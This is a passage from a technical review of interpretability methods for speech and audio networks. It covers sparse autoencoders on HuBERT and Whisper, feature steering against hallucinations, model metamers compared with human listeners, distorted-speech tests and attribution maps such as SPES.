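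*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* tests labels more strictly, using recordings that played no part in choosing them. It examines two networks, one that classifies music by genre and one that classifies it by instrument, each with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer. The labels were combinations of simple properties, such as "noisy and soft". A label passed the first stage if at least half of the new clips that fitted it strongly activated the neuron. It then had to pass a statistical test on further clips. Only 7 of the 32 neurons in the genre network and 9 of the 32 in the instrument network had labels that passed both stages. These networks receive 57 computed measurements instead of a spectrogram, so the proportions may not apply to speech. They still give reason for caution about labels such as EllenaR's, which came from listening to the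 clips that the ranking had selected.

### Sparse autoencoders

Units that respond to several things are a problem for any method that labels units one at a time. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern of activity across many units. A single unit then belongs to several patterns, so the recordings that excite it most are a mixture. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the separate patterns.

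Let $x$ be the activity of one layer at one moment, as a list of numbers. The autoencoder computes a longer list $f$ and uses it to rebuild the activity:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to reduce the error $\|x - \hat x\|^2$. The function $\sigma$ makes $f$ sparse by setting all but a few of its entries to zero. Each entry is called a feature. An active feature adds a multiple of its own fixed pattern (one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) to the rebuilt activity. Because so few features are active at once, each should represent something fairly specific. Researchers then rank recordings by how strongly they activate a feature instead of one of the original units.

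The most detailed application to speech is *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026). It covers HuBERT, a network that learns from speech without transcripts by predicting hidden parts of each recording, and the small version of Whisper. Both have 12 encoder layers, each producing 768 numbers for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Aparin and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, with 6,144 features, about 50 of them active at a time. They trained each autoencoder on nearly 2,800 hours of audio, about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds.

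To test whether the features belong to the network or are accidents of training the autoencoder, Aparin and colleagues trained a second set of autoencoders on HuBERT from different random starting weights. They counted two features as the same if both were active in more than half of the moments when at least one was. They used the same rule to look for features that HuBERT shares with Whisper, and made both comparisons on read English speech.

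| HuBERT layer | Features found again from another random start | Features with a counterpart in Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 of 6,144 (7%) | 50 |
| 4 | 1,768 (29%) | 95 |
| 7 | 2,930 (48%) | 65 |
| 10 | 4,295 (70%) | 125 |
| 12 | 3,164 (51%) | 180 |

Aparin and colleagues summarise their results as showing that more than 50% of features recur across training runs, but among these layers that is true only of 10 and 12. In layer 1, fewer than one in ten features recurred, so a label for a feature there may describe only one training run. For recordings of everyday sounds, the share of features that recurred in layer 12 fell to 30%.

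The two networks share at most 180 of 6,144 features, or 3%. Aparin and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks were trained on different data and for different tasks. Finding a feature in Whisper is therefore only weak evidence that a small keyword spotter contains it too.

Whisper and HuBERT both have features that respond to phonemes. Aparin and colleagues labelled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present more than half the time the feature was active. They then tested the labels on new speech, counting a moment as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. By this measure, 92% of moments were correct for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. The measure is generous because about 50 features are active at a time, and one correct label is enough even if the others are wrong.

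In a test with five speakers reading out the alphabet, information about each vowel was spread across many features. One or two features were enough for a simple classifier to tell one vowel letter from the others, but Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, to make "A" almost unrecognisable. The other vowels stayed recognisable until more than 27% had been removed. With a more constrained classifier, removing 160 to 400 features was enough, so the number depends on the method. A feature that responds to "A" may therefore not be necessary for recognising it.

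Aparin and colleagues also visualised features using real recordings. They took the clips that excited a feature most, cut out one second of mel spectrogram centred on a moment when the feature was active, and averaged the cutouts cell by cell. Patterns that occur at the same point in every cutout remain visible in the average, while the details of particular voices blur. For one feature in layer 11 of HuBERT, the energy was to the right of the centre, so the feature becomes active as speech begins. For another, it was to the left, so that feature becomes active as speech ends. Such an average looks like a synthesised spectrogram but comes entirely from recordings. As with an array built by gradient steps, there may be no sound that matches it exactly.

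Automatic labelling worked poorly for speech. It found features for ringing alarms and birdsong, but it described a feature that responds to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". The captioning model had learned mainly from music and everyday sounds, and it missed phonetic detail. A study of keyword features would still need human listeners or a phonetic transcript.

### Changing a feature to see what happens

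A list of recordings shows when a unit is active, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers intervene by changing the unit's activity and observing the output. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) points out that interpretability research on speech and audio still relies heavily on observation, but several recent studies have used interventions.

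Aparin and colleagues used their features to reduce a known fault in Whisper, which often writes fluent text when it receives only noise. They trained a classifier to predict this fault from the features, selected the 100 most informative, and shifted them in the opposite direction:

$$x_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,(f + \alpha s) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the selected features and 0 for the others, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, the share of noise recordings that Whisper treated as speech fell from 37% to 11%, while the error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. With $\alpha = 3$, false detections almost disappeared, but the error rate on real speech rose to 98.4%.

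A follow-up by Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, needed fewer features. Under a broader definition of hallucination, changing 25 features in the last encoder layer of the small Whisper model reduced hallucinations from 72.63% to 14.11% of noise recordings. For the large model, changing 10 features in each of two layers reduced them from 86.88% to 27.33%. English transcripts became only slightly worse, but in one set of Chinese recordings the small model's character error rate rose from 22% to 79%. Part of that increase came from the autoencoder itself, which had not been trained on Chinese.

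These experiments show that the features influence whether Whisper treats a sound as speech, but not what the features represent, because a classifier chose them without anyone having to listen to them. False detections can also fall because the network has stopped working, as happened when Aparin, Popov and colleagues made the same change in the first layer. False detections almost vanished, but the word error rate on clear speech reached 124% (it can exceed 100% because added words count as errors). The results in the last layer are convincing because the network could still recognise English.

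*Represented but Ignored* (2026) shows that a set of features can control a model's answer without matching anything a listener could name. The paper concerns audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings but tend to ignore tone of voice. Changing between 33 and 102 features made the models give the correct answer in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task. The features corresponded well to measurable properties of the sound for emotion but only weakly for intonation, where changing them still worked.

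Strengthening a unit shows whether it can affect the output, while switching it off shows whether the network relies on it. In the vowel experiment, one or two features were enough to identify "A", but removing the vowel took hundreds, which suggests how different the results of the two tests can be. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) applies both tests to neurons that respond to the same concept in sound and in text. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, combine the methods described so far. They find features with sparse autoencoders, name them from representative clips, and check the names with human raters and by strengthening the features.

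Glazer and colleagues ran the intervention that bears most closely on mishearing a word. They generated 700 spoken sentences in which one word was unexpected but sounded like a likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the likely word in 153 of them. They ran these sentences again, replacing the activity of one component at a time with its activity for white noise. This recovered the spoken word in 136 cases. Changes to the encoder could recover it in 130 cases, and changes to the decoder in 126.

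Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder, which people often assume deals only with sound, already favours likely words. Their results support a weaker claim, because at least 120 of the errors could be corrected in either half of the model, so a successful correction doesn't show where an error began. Glazer and colleagues also tried many components on each sentence, which made it easier to find one that worked. Still, recognising a word in a sentence clearly depends on more than its sound. This kind of error should matter less for most keyword spotters, which have only about a second of audio and no sentence to rely on.

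EllenaR tried a simpler intervention on a single clip, replacing half a second of the encoder's output with its output for empty audio. The words "answer hot questions" disappeared from the transcript and the rest stayed the same. For that clip at least, the information about a word was close to the time the speaker said it.

### Recordings compared with synthesised sounds

Real recordings avoid the main difficulties of synthesis. Every example is a possible sound, needs no vocoder, and is the kind of input the network will receive in use. Their weakness is that a cue in a recording always comes with other sounds. In Speech Commands, if a unit responded only to "st", the recordings that excite it most would all be of "stop", and a listener would call it a "stop" unit. Recordings of "stamp" and "stone" would reveal the mistake, but more clips from the same collection wouldn't.

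A synthesised sound could in principle contain the "st" alone. But a decoder trained on the same collection, like Soomro and colleagues' decoder, would probably add the "op", so a learned prior can lead listeners to the same wrong label as the recordings.

A ranking also includes only sounds in the collection. EllenaR names this as a limitation and suggests optimising sounds as a next step. A ranking can therefore show which recorded sound excites a network most, but not whether the keyword excites it more than every other possible sound.

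Both methods usually concentrate on a unit's strongest responses and miss whatever excites it moderately. With recordings, this is easy to correct by listening to clips further down the list, as EllenaR did for the "sh" neuron.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthesised images or photographs better help people predict what activates a group of units in Inception V1, an image classifier. Participants saw pictures that activated the group strongly and pictures that activated it weakly, either all synthesised or all photographs. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

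Participants chose correctly 82% of the time (plus or minus 4 points) with synthesised pictures and 92% of the time (plus or minus 2) with photographs. With photographs they were also more confident, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster on average. When they saw only one example picture, they were correct 65% of the time with synthesised pictures and 73% with photographs. People who knew the field did no better than people who didn't, and participants still did better with photographs on units that researchers had picked out as easy to interpret.

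The first experiment had 10 participants and the second, which confirmed its main results, had 23. The task somewhat favours photographs, because the two new pictures were also photographs from the same dataset. It measures how well people can predict a network's response to ordinary images, which is what most users want to know, but not whether they would recognise an unnatural image that excites the units even more.

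The audio studies described so far don't include this comparison. Wu and colleagues rated descriptions of real recordings, while Soomro and colleagues had listeners rate the clarity of synthesised words. The image experiment would be easy to adapt. Researchers could play several recorded or synthesised sounds that excite a unit, then ask listeners which of two new recordings excites it more. Listeners would have to remember the examples, since they can't compare nine sounds at a glance as they can nine pictures. The new recordings should include similar words, such as "stamp" for a unit thought to detect "stop". Otherwise, listeners who were wrong about what the unit detects could still get every answer right.

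## Whether people recognise what the network treats as the same word

A network may respond the same way to "yes" and to many sounds that nobody has recorded, even if people hear no word in those sounds. Researchers test for this with model metamers, which are synthetic inputs that produce nearly the same activity at some stage of a network as a given natural input. They make one from a recording of a word, play it to people who haven't heard the recording, and ask which word it contains. This is a strict listening test, and because the same procedure works on photographs, it also lets researchers compare sound and images directly.

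The term comes from research on colour vision. *New Models of Human Hearing via Machine Learning* (McDermott, 2021) gives the example of a tungsten bulb and a colour monitor. Their light can look identical despite containing different mixtures of wavelengths, because the eye has only three kinds of colour sensor and each kind responds equally to both lights.

### Making a metamer from noise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers of speech as follows.

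1. Run a two-second recording through the network and store the activity $A$ at one stage.
2. Create a waveform of very faint white noise and compute its activity $A'$ at the same stage.
3. Change the waveform slightly, by gradient descent, to reduce the mismatch

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

4. Repeat step 3 for 24,000 steps, halving the maximum step size after every 3,000.

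The weights stay fixed, as in activation maximisation, but the search matches the network's activity for a recorded word instead of maximising a score. Unlike most feature inversion, it uses neither a prior nor a trained inverter to fill in missing detail.

Many networks replace negative values with zero. A unit stuck at zero has a gradient of zero, which gives the search no information about how to activate it, and faint noise leaves many units in that state. Feather and colleagues solved this problem by setting the gradient of the zeroing operation to 1 at the matched stage, whatever the input value.

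The search never reaches an exact match, so a metamer had to pass two checks before anyone listened to it. First, the network activity it produced had to resemble the original's far more closely than expected by chance. Feather and colleagues measured the resemblance in three ways and compared each result with those for 1,000,000 random pairs of training recordings. Second, the network had to assign the metamer the same word as the original. Very few metamers passed the first check and failed the second.

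In these networks each stage depends only on the one before, so matching one stage also matches all later stages, including the final answer, but earlier stages can differ. A metamer from an early stage is therefore close to the original recording, while one from a late stage can be any sound that the network treats as equivalent by that stage.

Listeners only have to recognise the word in the metamer, not find it indistinguishable from the recording. A network trained only to recognise words may reasonably discard information about who is speaking, so the metamer's voice may be noticeably different. If a network processed words as people do, people would recognise the word in every metamer from every stage. But passing the test proves little, because a network that copied its input from stage to stage would also pass, since its metamers would be the original recordings.

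### Listening for one word in 793

*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) reported the first experiments of this kind. In them, people recognised metamers from the early layers of sound and image networks but not from the deeper ones. The 2023 study used more networks and larger groups of people.

The paper's two speech networks both start with a cochleagram, which is similar to a spectrogram but imitates the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates frequencies. A bank of filters splits the sound into frequency channels, and the cochleagram records how the amplitude in each channel changes over time. In an earlier version of the paper, *Model metamers illuminate divergences between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2022) report that they matched the cochleagram's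 parameters to estimates of the human ear's frequency tuning. Training does not change these parameters.

The rest of each network is convolutional. CochResNet50 uses ResNet50, a design common in image recognition, and CochCNN9 has nine stages. Because the search adjusts the waveform itself, every metamer is a playable sound.

Feather and colleagues took 400 two-second clips from recordings of the *Wall Street Journal* read aloud, each with a different word at its midpoint. Twenty online listeners per experiment typed the word they heard, choosing from 793 possible words. Each listener heard each clip only once, either as the original or as a metamer from one stage, so they could not rely on an earlier hearing. Unlike the raters in Soomro and colleagues' study, they were not shown the word beforehand. Listeners had to pass a headphone test and a short trial run, and get at least 15 of 16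 easy check questions right.

People identified 86.3% of the words in unaltered clips in an earlier laboratory version of the task, and the online listeners did about as well. Random guessing would be right 0.13% of the time. For both networks, people's recognition of the metamers fell steeply at the late stages, while the network's recognition stayed high. The late-stage metamers sounded like noise and looked like it in a cochleagram. The networks could have answered "null" instead of choosing one of the 793 words, but they labelled these noises with the original words.

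### The same test with pictures

For images, Feather and colleagues tested ten standard networks with 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Viewers saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Twenty-two people took part for the first five networks and 21 for the other five, which were trained on larger image collections.

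The outcome was the same as for speech. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. Viewers' wrong answers at these stages showed no consistent pattern, so the pictures did not reliably resemble some other object. Four image networks trained without labels gave similar results, so training on category names is not the cause. Image networks' tendency to rely on texture more than shape is not the cause either, because training that reduced it did not make the metamers more recognisable.

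The differences between a spectrogram and a picture can't be the main reason people fail to recognise late-stage metamers of speech, because these metamers are valid sounds and people have the same trouble with metamers from image networks.

The rates for sound and images are harder to compare, because one task has 793 possible answers and the other has 16. If people recognise a share $k$ of the items and guess at random among $n$ answers for the rest, the proportion they get right is

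$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

People who recognised none of the pictures would still get 6.25% of them right by guessing. A score of 20% would therefore mean that they recognised about 15% of the pictures, whereas the same score for words would mean that they recognised nearly 20% of the words.

People also use partial information when they guess. Someone who can tell only that a picture shows an animal has five categories left and will be right one time in five, but a listener who catches only the vowel of a word still has many candidates. Word scoring is also all or nothing, so a listener who answers "three" for "tree" gets no more credit than one who heard only noise. Feather and colleagues note that the 16-way choice inflates scores for badly distorted images.

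A lower curve for speech would therefore not show that speech networks are less like people than image networks are. Comparing how each curve falls from its own starting point is safer. The curves start at similar points, with 86.3% correct for speech and 88.8% for natural images shown to people in the laboratory.

### Changing the network to make its metamers recognisable

Part of the problem comes from how networks shrink their data. If a layer keeps every second value, the sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 both become 1, 1, 1, and no later layer can tell them apart. Engineers call this aliasing. Smoothing the values first prevents it. If the layer averages each value with its neighbour, the first sequence becomes a row of 0.5s and the second stays a row of 1s.

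A network with aliasing treats some rapid fluctuations as equivalent to steady patterns, so its metamers can be full of fluctuations that people hear. In the 2019 experiments, changing the pooling steps to reduce aliasing made metamers of speech easier to recognise, but those from the deepest layers remained unrecognisable. In 2023, a similar change to an image network made metamers from the intermediate stages much easier to recognise but helped very little at the last stages.

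Adversarial training had a larger effect on the late stages. In this method, a program finds a small change to each training input that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. In a speech network with a cochleagram, the program can change either the waveform or the cochleagram, and Feather and colleagues tried both.

Adversarial training with changes to the waveform made metamers significantly easier to recognise in four of five networks. Adversarial training with changes to the cochleagram made them easier to recognise in every network, and by more. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, so training on slightly noisy input isn't enough. Many late-stage metamers remained unrecognisable after either kind of adversarial training.

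A possible reason for the cochleagram's advantage is that changes there can alter each cell separately, including in ways that no sound could, so the network has to withstand a wider range of changes. Feather and colleagues did not test this explanation.

It is also unclear why adversarial training helps. An adversarial example of "no" is a sound that people still hear as "no" but that the network labels as something else. A metamer is the reverse, a sound that the network still labels "no" but that people may not hear as "no". Training against adversarial examples teaches the network to give the label "no" to more of the sounds that people hear as "no". It doesn't require the network to withhold that label from other sounds, yet the network partly learns to do so. In *Study*, the McGovern Institute's news article about the research, Feather says that the researchers don't really know why.

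Resistance to adversarial examples does not predict well how recognisable a network's metamers are, either. Across 17 speech networks the correlation between the two was 0.63, but most of it came from the difference between networks with adversarial training and those without. Among the adversarially trained networks there was no obvious relationship.

For images, Feather and colleagues also left a network unchanged and added a smoothness penalty to the search for metamers. This made the pictures more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did. A strong penalty also made it harder to match the original activity. With the strongest one, only 2 of 400 metamers from an early stage matched well enough to pass the checks. They point out that sound has no obvious equivalent penalty. A penalty also defeats the purpose of the test in the same way as a learned prior.

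### Shared and idiosyncratic invariances

An invariance is a kind of change in the input that leaves a network's activity the same. Any good word recogniser needs some invariances, for example to the pitch of the voice. Others may be accidents of one network's design and training. Feather and colleagues call these idiosyncratic.

To separate the two, they gave each network's metamers to all the other networks trained on the same kind of input. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the standard image networks. Metamers from the standard CochResNet50 were recognised somewhat better, perhaps because all the speech networks share the same cochleagram. Those from adversarially trained networks were recognised better still. Across 144 stages of the speech networks, other networks' average success at recognising the metamers closely followed people's.

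If a network ignores the pitch of the voice and, by accident, a certain high-frequency crackle, its metamers will vary arbitrarily in both. People and other networks can cope with an unusual pitch, but the crackle may interfere with their recognition of the word. Metamers are therefore hard for people and other networks to recognise for the same reason. Soomro and colleagues' sounds made without a prior fit this account, since a second classifier with the same design seldom accepted them.

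Metamers from early stages are nearly the original speech, which everyone recognises, and those from late stages are mostly noise, which almost no one recognises. Any two competent recognisers would agree to some extent across such a range, so the close correlation does not mean that the other networks process speech as people do. The correlation is still useful, because researchers can use other networks to screen metamers cheaply before paying for listeners.

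In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly on images. They searched for a single picture that matched the activity of several networks at once, taking ten steps for each network in turn, for 40,000 steps in total. Such a picture can vary only in ways that all the networks ignore, which rules out accidental invariances that they don't share. With four convolutional networks, metamers from a stage 80% of the way through stayed recognisable, whereas those from a single network did not. Groups of standard transformers did not show this benefit.

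Lukas and colleagues judged the pictures with other networks and measures of image quality instead of human viewers. Matching four networks also constrains the picture more than matching one, so it might be clearer simply because less of it is free to vary. A fair control would match a single network on as many activity values. The method would be easy to apply to keyword spotters, since researchers can quickly train several small ones on Speech Commands.

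People might have idiosyncratic invariances too. Perhaps each listener would hear "yes" in some strange noise where nobody else would, but we can't search for that noise because we can't compute gradients through a brain. Feather and colleagues reply that simple changes to the networks greatly reduced such invariances, so a recognition system doesn't need to have many of them.

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, look for human metamers without needing a network that already resembles a person. They change a photograph in directions taken from a network and use each viewer's answers to find the point at which the change becomes noticeable. Viewers were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to changes based on its late ones, which Kamao and colleagues take as a sign that the early layers match human vision less well. Feather and colleagues found the largest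 discrepancies at late stages, but they tested whether people can name what a picture shows, while Kamao and colleagues tested whether two pictures look the same. A similar experiment with spoken words would take longer per trial, because listeners have to hear the sounds one after another.

### What an unrecognisable metamer implies

In one sense of "hearing", a network whose metamers sound like noise does not hear the word, because it treats as the same word some sounds in which people hear no word. The test establishes this mismatch without any assumption about how the network works.

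Metamers give much weaker evidence about how networks handle real speech. McDermott describes a network, similar to CochCNN9, that chooses among 600 words. He compared it with people on clean speech and on speech in four kinds of background noise at five levels each, 21 conditions in all. The network and the listeners tended to score low in the same conditions, and the squared correlation between their scores was 0.94. Networks of this kind can therefore behave much like people on recordings but very differently from them on sounds made from the networks' own gradients.

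Metamers also show what a network ignores, which is different from the cues it uses. A network might separate "tree" from "three" by the burst or hiss at the start, as people do, and ignore everything after it. A metamer of "tree" could then be a faint burst followed by a loud crackle. Nobody would hear "tree" in it, even though the network uses the right cue on real recordings. A network could also rely on the wrong cue, such as the length of the vowel, and still have recognisable metamers at its early stages, where it has not yet discarded much.

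This defence of the networks has limits, because the noise in a finished metamer is not left over from the start of the search. The networks take about 20,000 samples per second, so a two-second clip has 40,000. The starting noise has a standard deviation of $10^{-7}$, which gives the whole waveform a size (the square root of the sum of its squared samples) of about

$$10^{-7} \times \sqrt{40{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-5}$$

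The largest step allowed at first has a size of 1, which is 50,000 times that of the starting noise, so the search itself added nearly all of the audible noise. To a first approximation, each step changes the waveform only in ways that affect the activity at the matched stage. Much of the noise must therefore have helped at some point to reproduce the activity that speech causes, which means these networks respond to patterns that people do not hear as speech.

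A single metamer also doesn't show how common such sounds are. The sounds that match a late stage include the original recording as well as the noise, and the search does not sample them evenly. Feather and colleagues mention that the search could favour a network's idiosyncratic invariances, although they know of no reason why it should.

The brain may have something like the network's representation even when people can't recognise the metamers. Other experiments suggest that human hearing uses averages of sound over time, for instance to recognise textures such as rain, but metamers that match only these averages are unrecognisable as speech. Some late stage in a speech network could likewise represent something that human hearing uses but that isn't enough to identify a word. Feather and colleagues also suggest that brains may keep even irrelevant information, perhaps by representing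 the word and the speaker separately. Training a network only on words doesn't require it to keep information about the speaker.

No one seems to have run the test on a keyword spotter. A network that distinguishes 35 words needs less detail than one that distinguishes 793, so its late stages could discard more, and its metamers might sound even less like speech. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) instead applies the method to networks that process graphs. *Musical Metamerism with Time--Frequency Scattering* (2026) describes how to make metamers of any music recording but leaves tests of how people perceive them for later.

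### Speech distorted in known ways

Researchers can also compare people with networks by distorting real speech by controlled amounts. The distorted speech is closer to ordinary speech than late-stage metamers are, and the researcher knows exactly what each distortion destroys. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, tested four speech recognisers, including convolutional, recurrent and transformer designs, on eight distortions. They took the human results from earlier experiments and compared the shapes of the human and network curves by eye.

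| Distortion | People | Recognisers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the samples within short windows | Get worse quickly as the windows lengthen | Same pattern, with speech unrecognisable at about 2 ms |
| Playing each short window backwards | Perfect with windows of 5 to 50 ms, partly successful above 100 ms | Very similar |
| Speeding speech up or slowing it down | Cope up to a factor of 3 or 4, with a faster decline for sped-up speech | Same curve, including the difference between fast and slow |
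| Averaging blocks of the spectrogram, like pixelating a picture | Do better than with reversed windows of the same length | Same advantage |
| Mixing the loudness changes of speech with the fine detail of noise | Improve as the number of frequency bands increases | Same improvement |
| Covering or silencing part of the speech at intervals | Do well at some interval lengths and poorly at others | Differ from one another, with one transformer closest to people |
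| Speeding speech up, then inserting silences | Recover when the silences restore the original duration | Get steadily worse as the silences lengthen |

Covering speech with noise and replacing it with silence are two separate distortions, which brings the total to eight.

People and the recognisers agree in the first five rows even though neither had been trained on such speech, which suggests that both draw on information at similar time scales. Reversing speech in 20-millisecond windows, for example, leaves the order of the phonemes intact, while reversing it in windows of several hundred milliseconds scrambles whole syllables.

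Adolfi and colleagues warn that similar curves may reflect the properties of speech more than those of the recognisers. If the information about a word lies in certain frequencies and time scales, any system that uses it will fail when a distortion destroys it, however the system works inside. The same objection applies to McDermott's network and his listeners, whose similar pattern of errors in background noise is compatible with similar processing but can't establish it.

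The disagreement in the last row is more informative, because inserting silences removes nothing from the speech. People struggle to understand speech played about three times too fast, but they understand much more of it when it is cut into short pieces, with silences between them that restore the original duration. None of the four recognisers showed this recovery at any setting Adolfi and colleagues tried.

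One explanation is that rhythms in the brain process speech in chunks of a certain length, and the silences give each chunk enough time. Another is that the silences restore the timing of the rises in loudness that mark syllables. The recognisers have no mechanism like the first, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that different training or a larger network would not supply one. They still suggest training recognisers on the distorted speech, which could make them more robust even if they did not process speech as people do.

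*From sound to source* makes a similar comparison for everyday sounds, using natural recordings, distorted recordings and scenes with several sources. Networks trained on large collections of sounds came closest to people, both in overall accuracy and in which conditions were hardest. But all the networks were less robust than people, and none fully reproduced the human pattern of results.

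## Which parts of a spoken word decide the answer

An attribution map marks the parts of a recording that most affected a network's answer. For a spectrogram, the map is an array of the same size with a score in each cell. It applies to a single decision, whereas feature visualisation describes a unit or a class in general. If a network labels a clip "tree", the map might show that the answer depended on the first 50 milliseconds, but not which other sounds the network would accept as "tree". *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* points out that most methods for explaining audio networks work on the input in this way and don't explain what the hidden neurons encode.

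The simplest map uses the same gradient as activation maximisation. *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) defines it for DeepSpeech, a recogniser that outputs a probability for each letter:

$$A_{j,k} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{j,k}}\right|$$

Here $x_{j,k}$ is one cell of the input and $S_c$ is the probability of letter $c$. An attribution map uses this gradient once, at the recording itself, whereas activation maximisation follows it for many steps, moving the input away from any recording it started from. Attribution maps are most relevant to the third sense of "hearing" a keyword, in which the network relies on the phonetic cues that people use.

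### Maps for spoken digits

Recognising spoken digits is much like keyword spotting, because the network chooses among a few short words. Researchers have applied attribution methods to both tasks, and one group applied SHAP, which is based on game theory, to a wake-word detector. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) introduced AudioMNIST, a collection in which 60 people say each digit from 0 to 9 fifty times. They trained one network on spectrograms, which reached 95.82% accuracy on the digits, and another on waveforms, which reached 92.53%. They also trained both designs to tell male speakers from female ones.

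Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the output score and divides it among the units below in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ added to unit $j$'s activation. Each unit sums the shares it receives and divides the total among the units below it, until all the relevance has reached the input.

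For a "zero" and a "one" from the same woman, the maps marked different regions of the spectrogram, but Becker and colleagues found it difficult to link these regions to phonemes. The maps for speaker gender were easier to read. Most of the relevance lay at low frequencies, which suggested that the network used the pitch of the voice. To test this, Becker and colleagues rescaled the frequency axis so that men's harmonics lay about where women's usually do, and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, below the 50% that guessing would give, so the network mostly gave the opposite answer. But rescaling the axis moves the formants along with the harmonics, so the test can't show which of the two the network used.

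For a waveform, the relevance map has one value per sample. Becker and colleagues set 1% of the samples to zero and measured digit accuracy again. It fell from 92.53% to 92% when they chose the samples at random, to 85% when they chose the loudest, and to 77% when they chose the most relevant. The map therefore identified important samples better than loudness did, but it did not identify a phonetic cue. Becker and colleagues suggest that the network may mainly follow the overall outline of the waveform, which random deletions leave intact.

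A relevance signal has no frequency axis. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) adds one by placing a Fourier transform and its inverse in front of the network. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the network gives the same answers, but relevance can be read between them as a score for each frequency or spectrogram cell. *Understanding and Visualizing Raw Waveform-based CNNs* (Muckenhirn, Abrol and Magimai.-Doss, 2019) uses guided backpropagation to study what raw-waveform networks learn from speech for different tasks. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

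### SPES, and the test with "so" and "no"

Another approach is to hide parts of the spectrogram and see how the answer changes. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) adapts this to recognisers that write a transcript one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

1. Group neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches, so that a patch tends to follow a formant or a stretch of hiss. The program does this at three levels of detail, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of audio (fewer for long recordings).
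2. Select each patch with a probability of one half, and set the selected patches to the recording's average energy.
3. Run the recogniser on the masked spectrogram and measure how far its probabilities for the token have moved.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 20,000 masked versions, then give each cell the average change over the versions in which it was masked.

The change in step 3 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

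$$r = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{\tilde p(w)}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, with $p$ for the original spectrogram and $\tilde p$ for the masked one. A cell's score is then

$$S = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,(1-M_i)}{\sum_i (1-M_i)}$$

where $M_i$ is 0 if version $i$ masks the cell and 1 if it doesn't. Other patches are masked in the same versions, but the choice is random, so their effects are about the same for every cell and mostly cancel when we compare cells.

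To check the maps, Fucci and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring cells in steps of 5% and recorded how quickly transcription errors rose. They measured this as the area under the error curve, so a higher number means that the map ranked the important cells nearer the top. SPES scored 92.54, compared with 71.39 when it masked single cells instead of patches and 87.44 when it measured only the drop in the chosen token's probability.

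They then compared 143 recordings of "so" with 46 of "no". The two words share a vowel and differ in their first consonant. The "s" is a hiss with most of its energy above 4,000 hertz, and the "n" is a murmur at about 250 to 300 hertz. If the maps follow phonetic cues, the two words' maps should match on the vowel and differ on the consonant, and the averaged maps did. Both words had peaks near 500 and 1,200 hertz, which fit the vowel, while "so" also had high scores above 4,000 hertz and "no" had a clear peak around 300 hertz.

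This is encouraging, but a much cruder method could pass the same test. "So" has strong energy at high frequencies and "no" at low ones, so a map that marked only the loud parts of each word would also separate them. Masking is somewhat biased towards loud parts, because replacing a cell with the average changes little if the cell was already near the average. The deletion results are better evidence that the maps reflect what the recogniser uses.

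### Which cues a large recogniser uses

*Echoes of Phonetics* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) applied SPES to vowels, fricatives (sounds made with a hiss, such as "s" and "th") and plosives (sounds such as "t", made by blocking the air and then releasing it). The recogniser has 113 million weights, with a Conformer encoder, which mixes convolution with attention, and a transformer decoder. The recordings came from TIMIT, a collection of read American English in which experts have marked where each phoneme begins and ends. The researchers kept the 2,191 of 3,150 recordings that the recogniser transcribed correctly.

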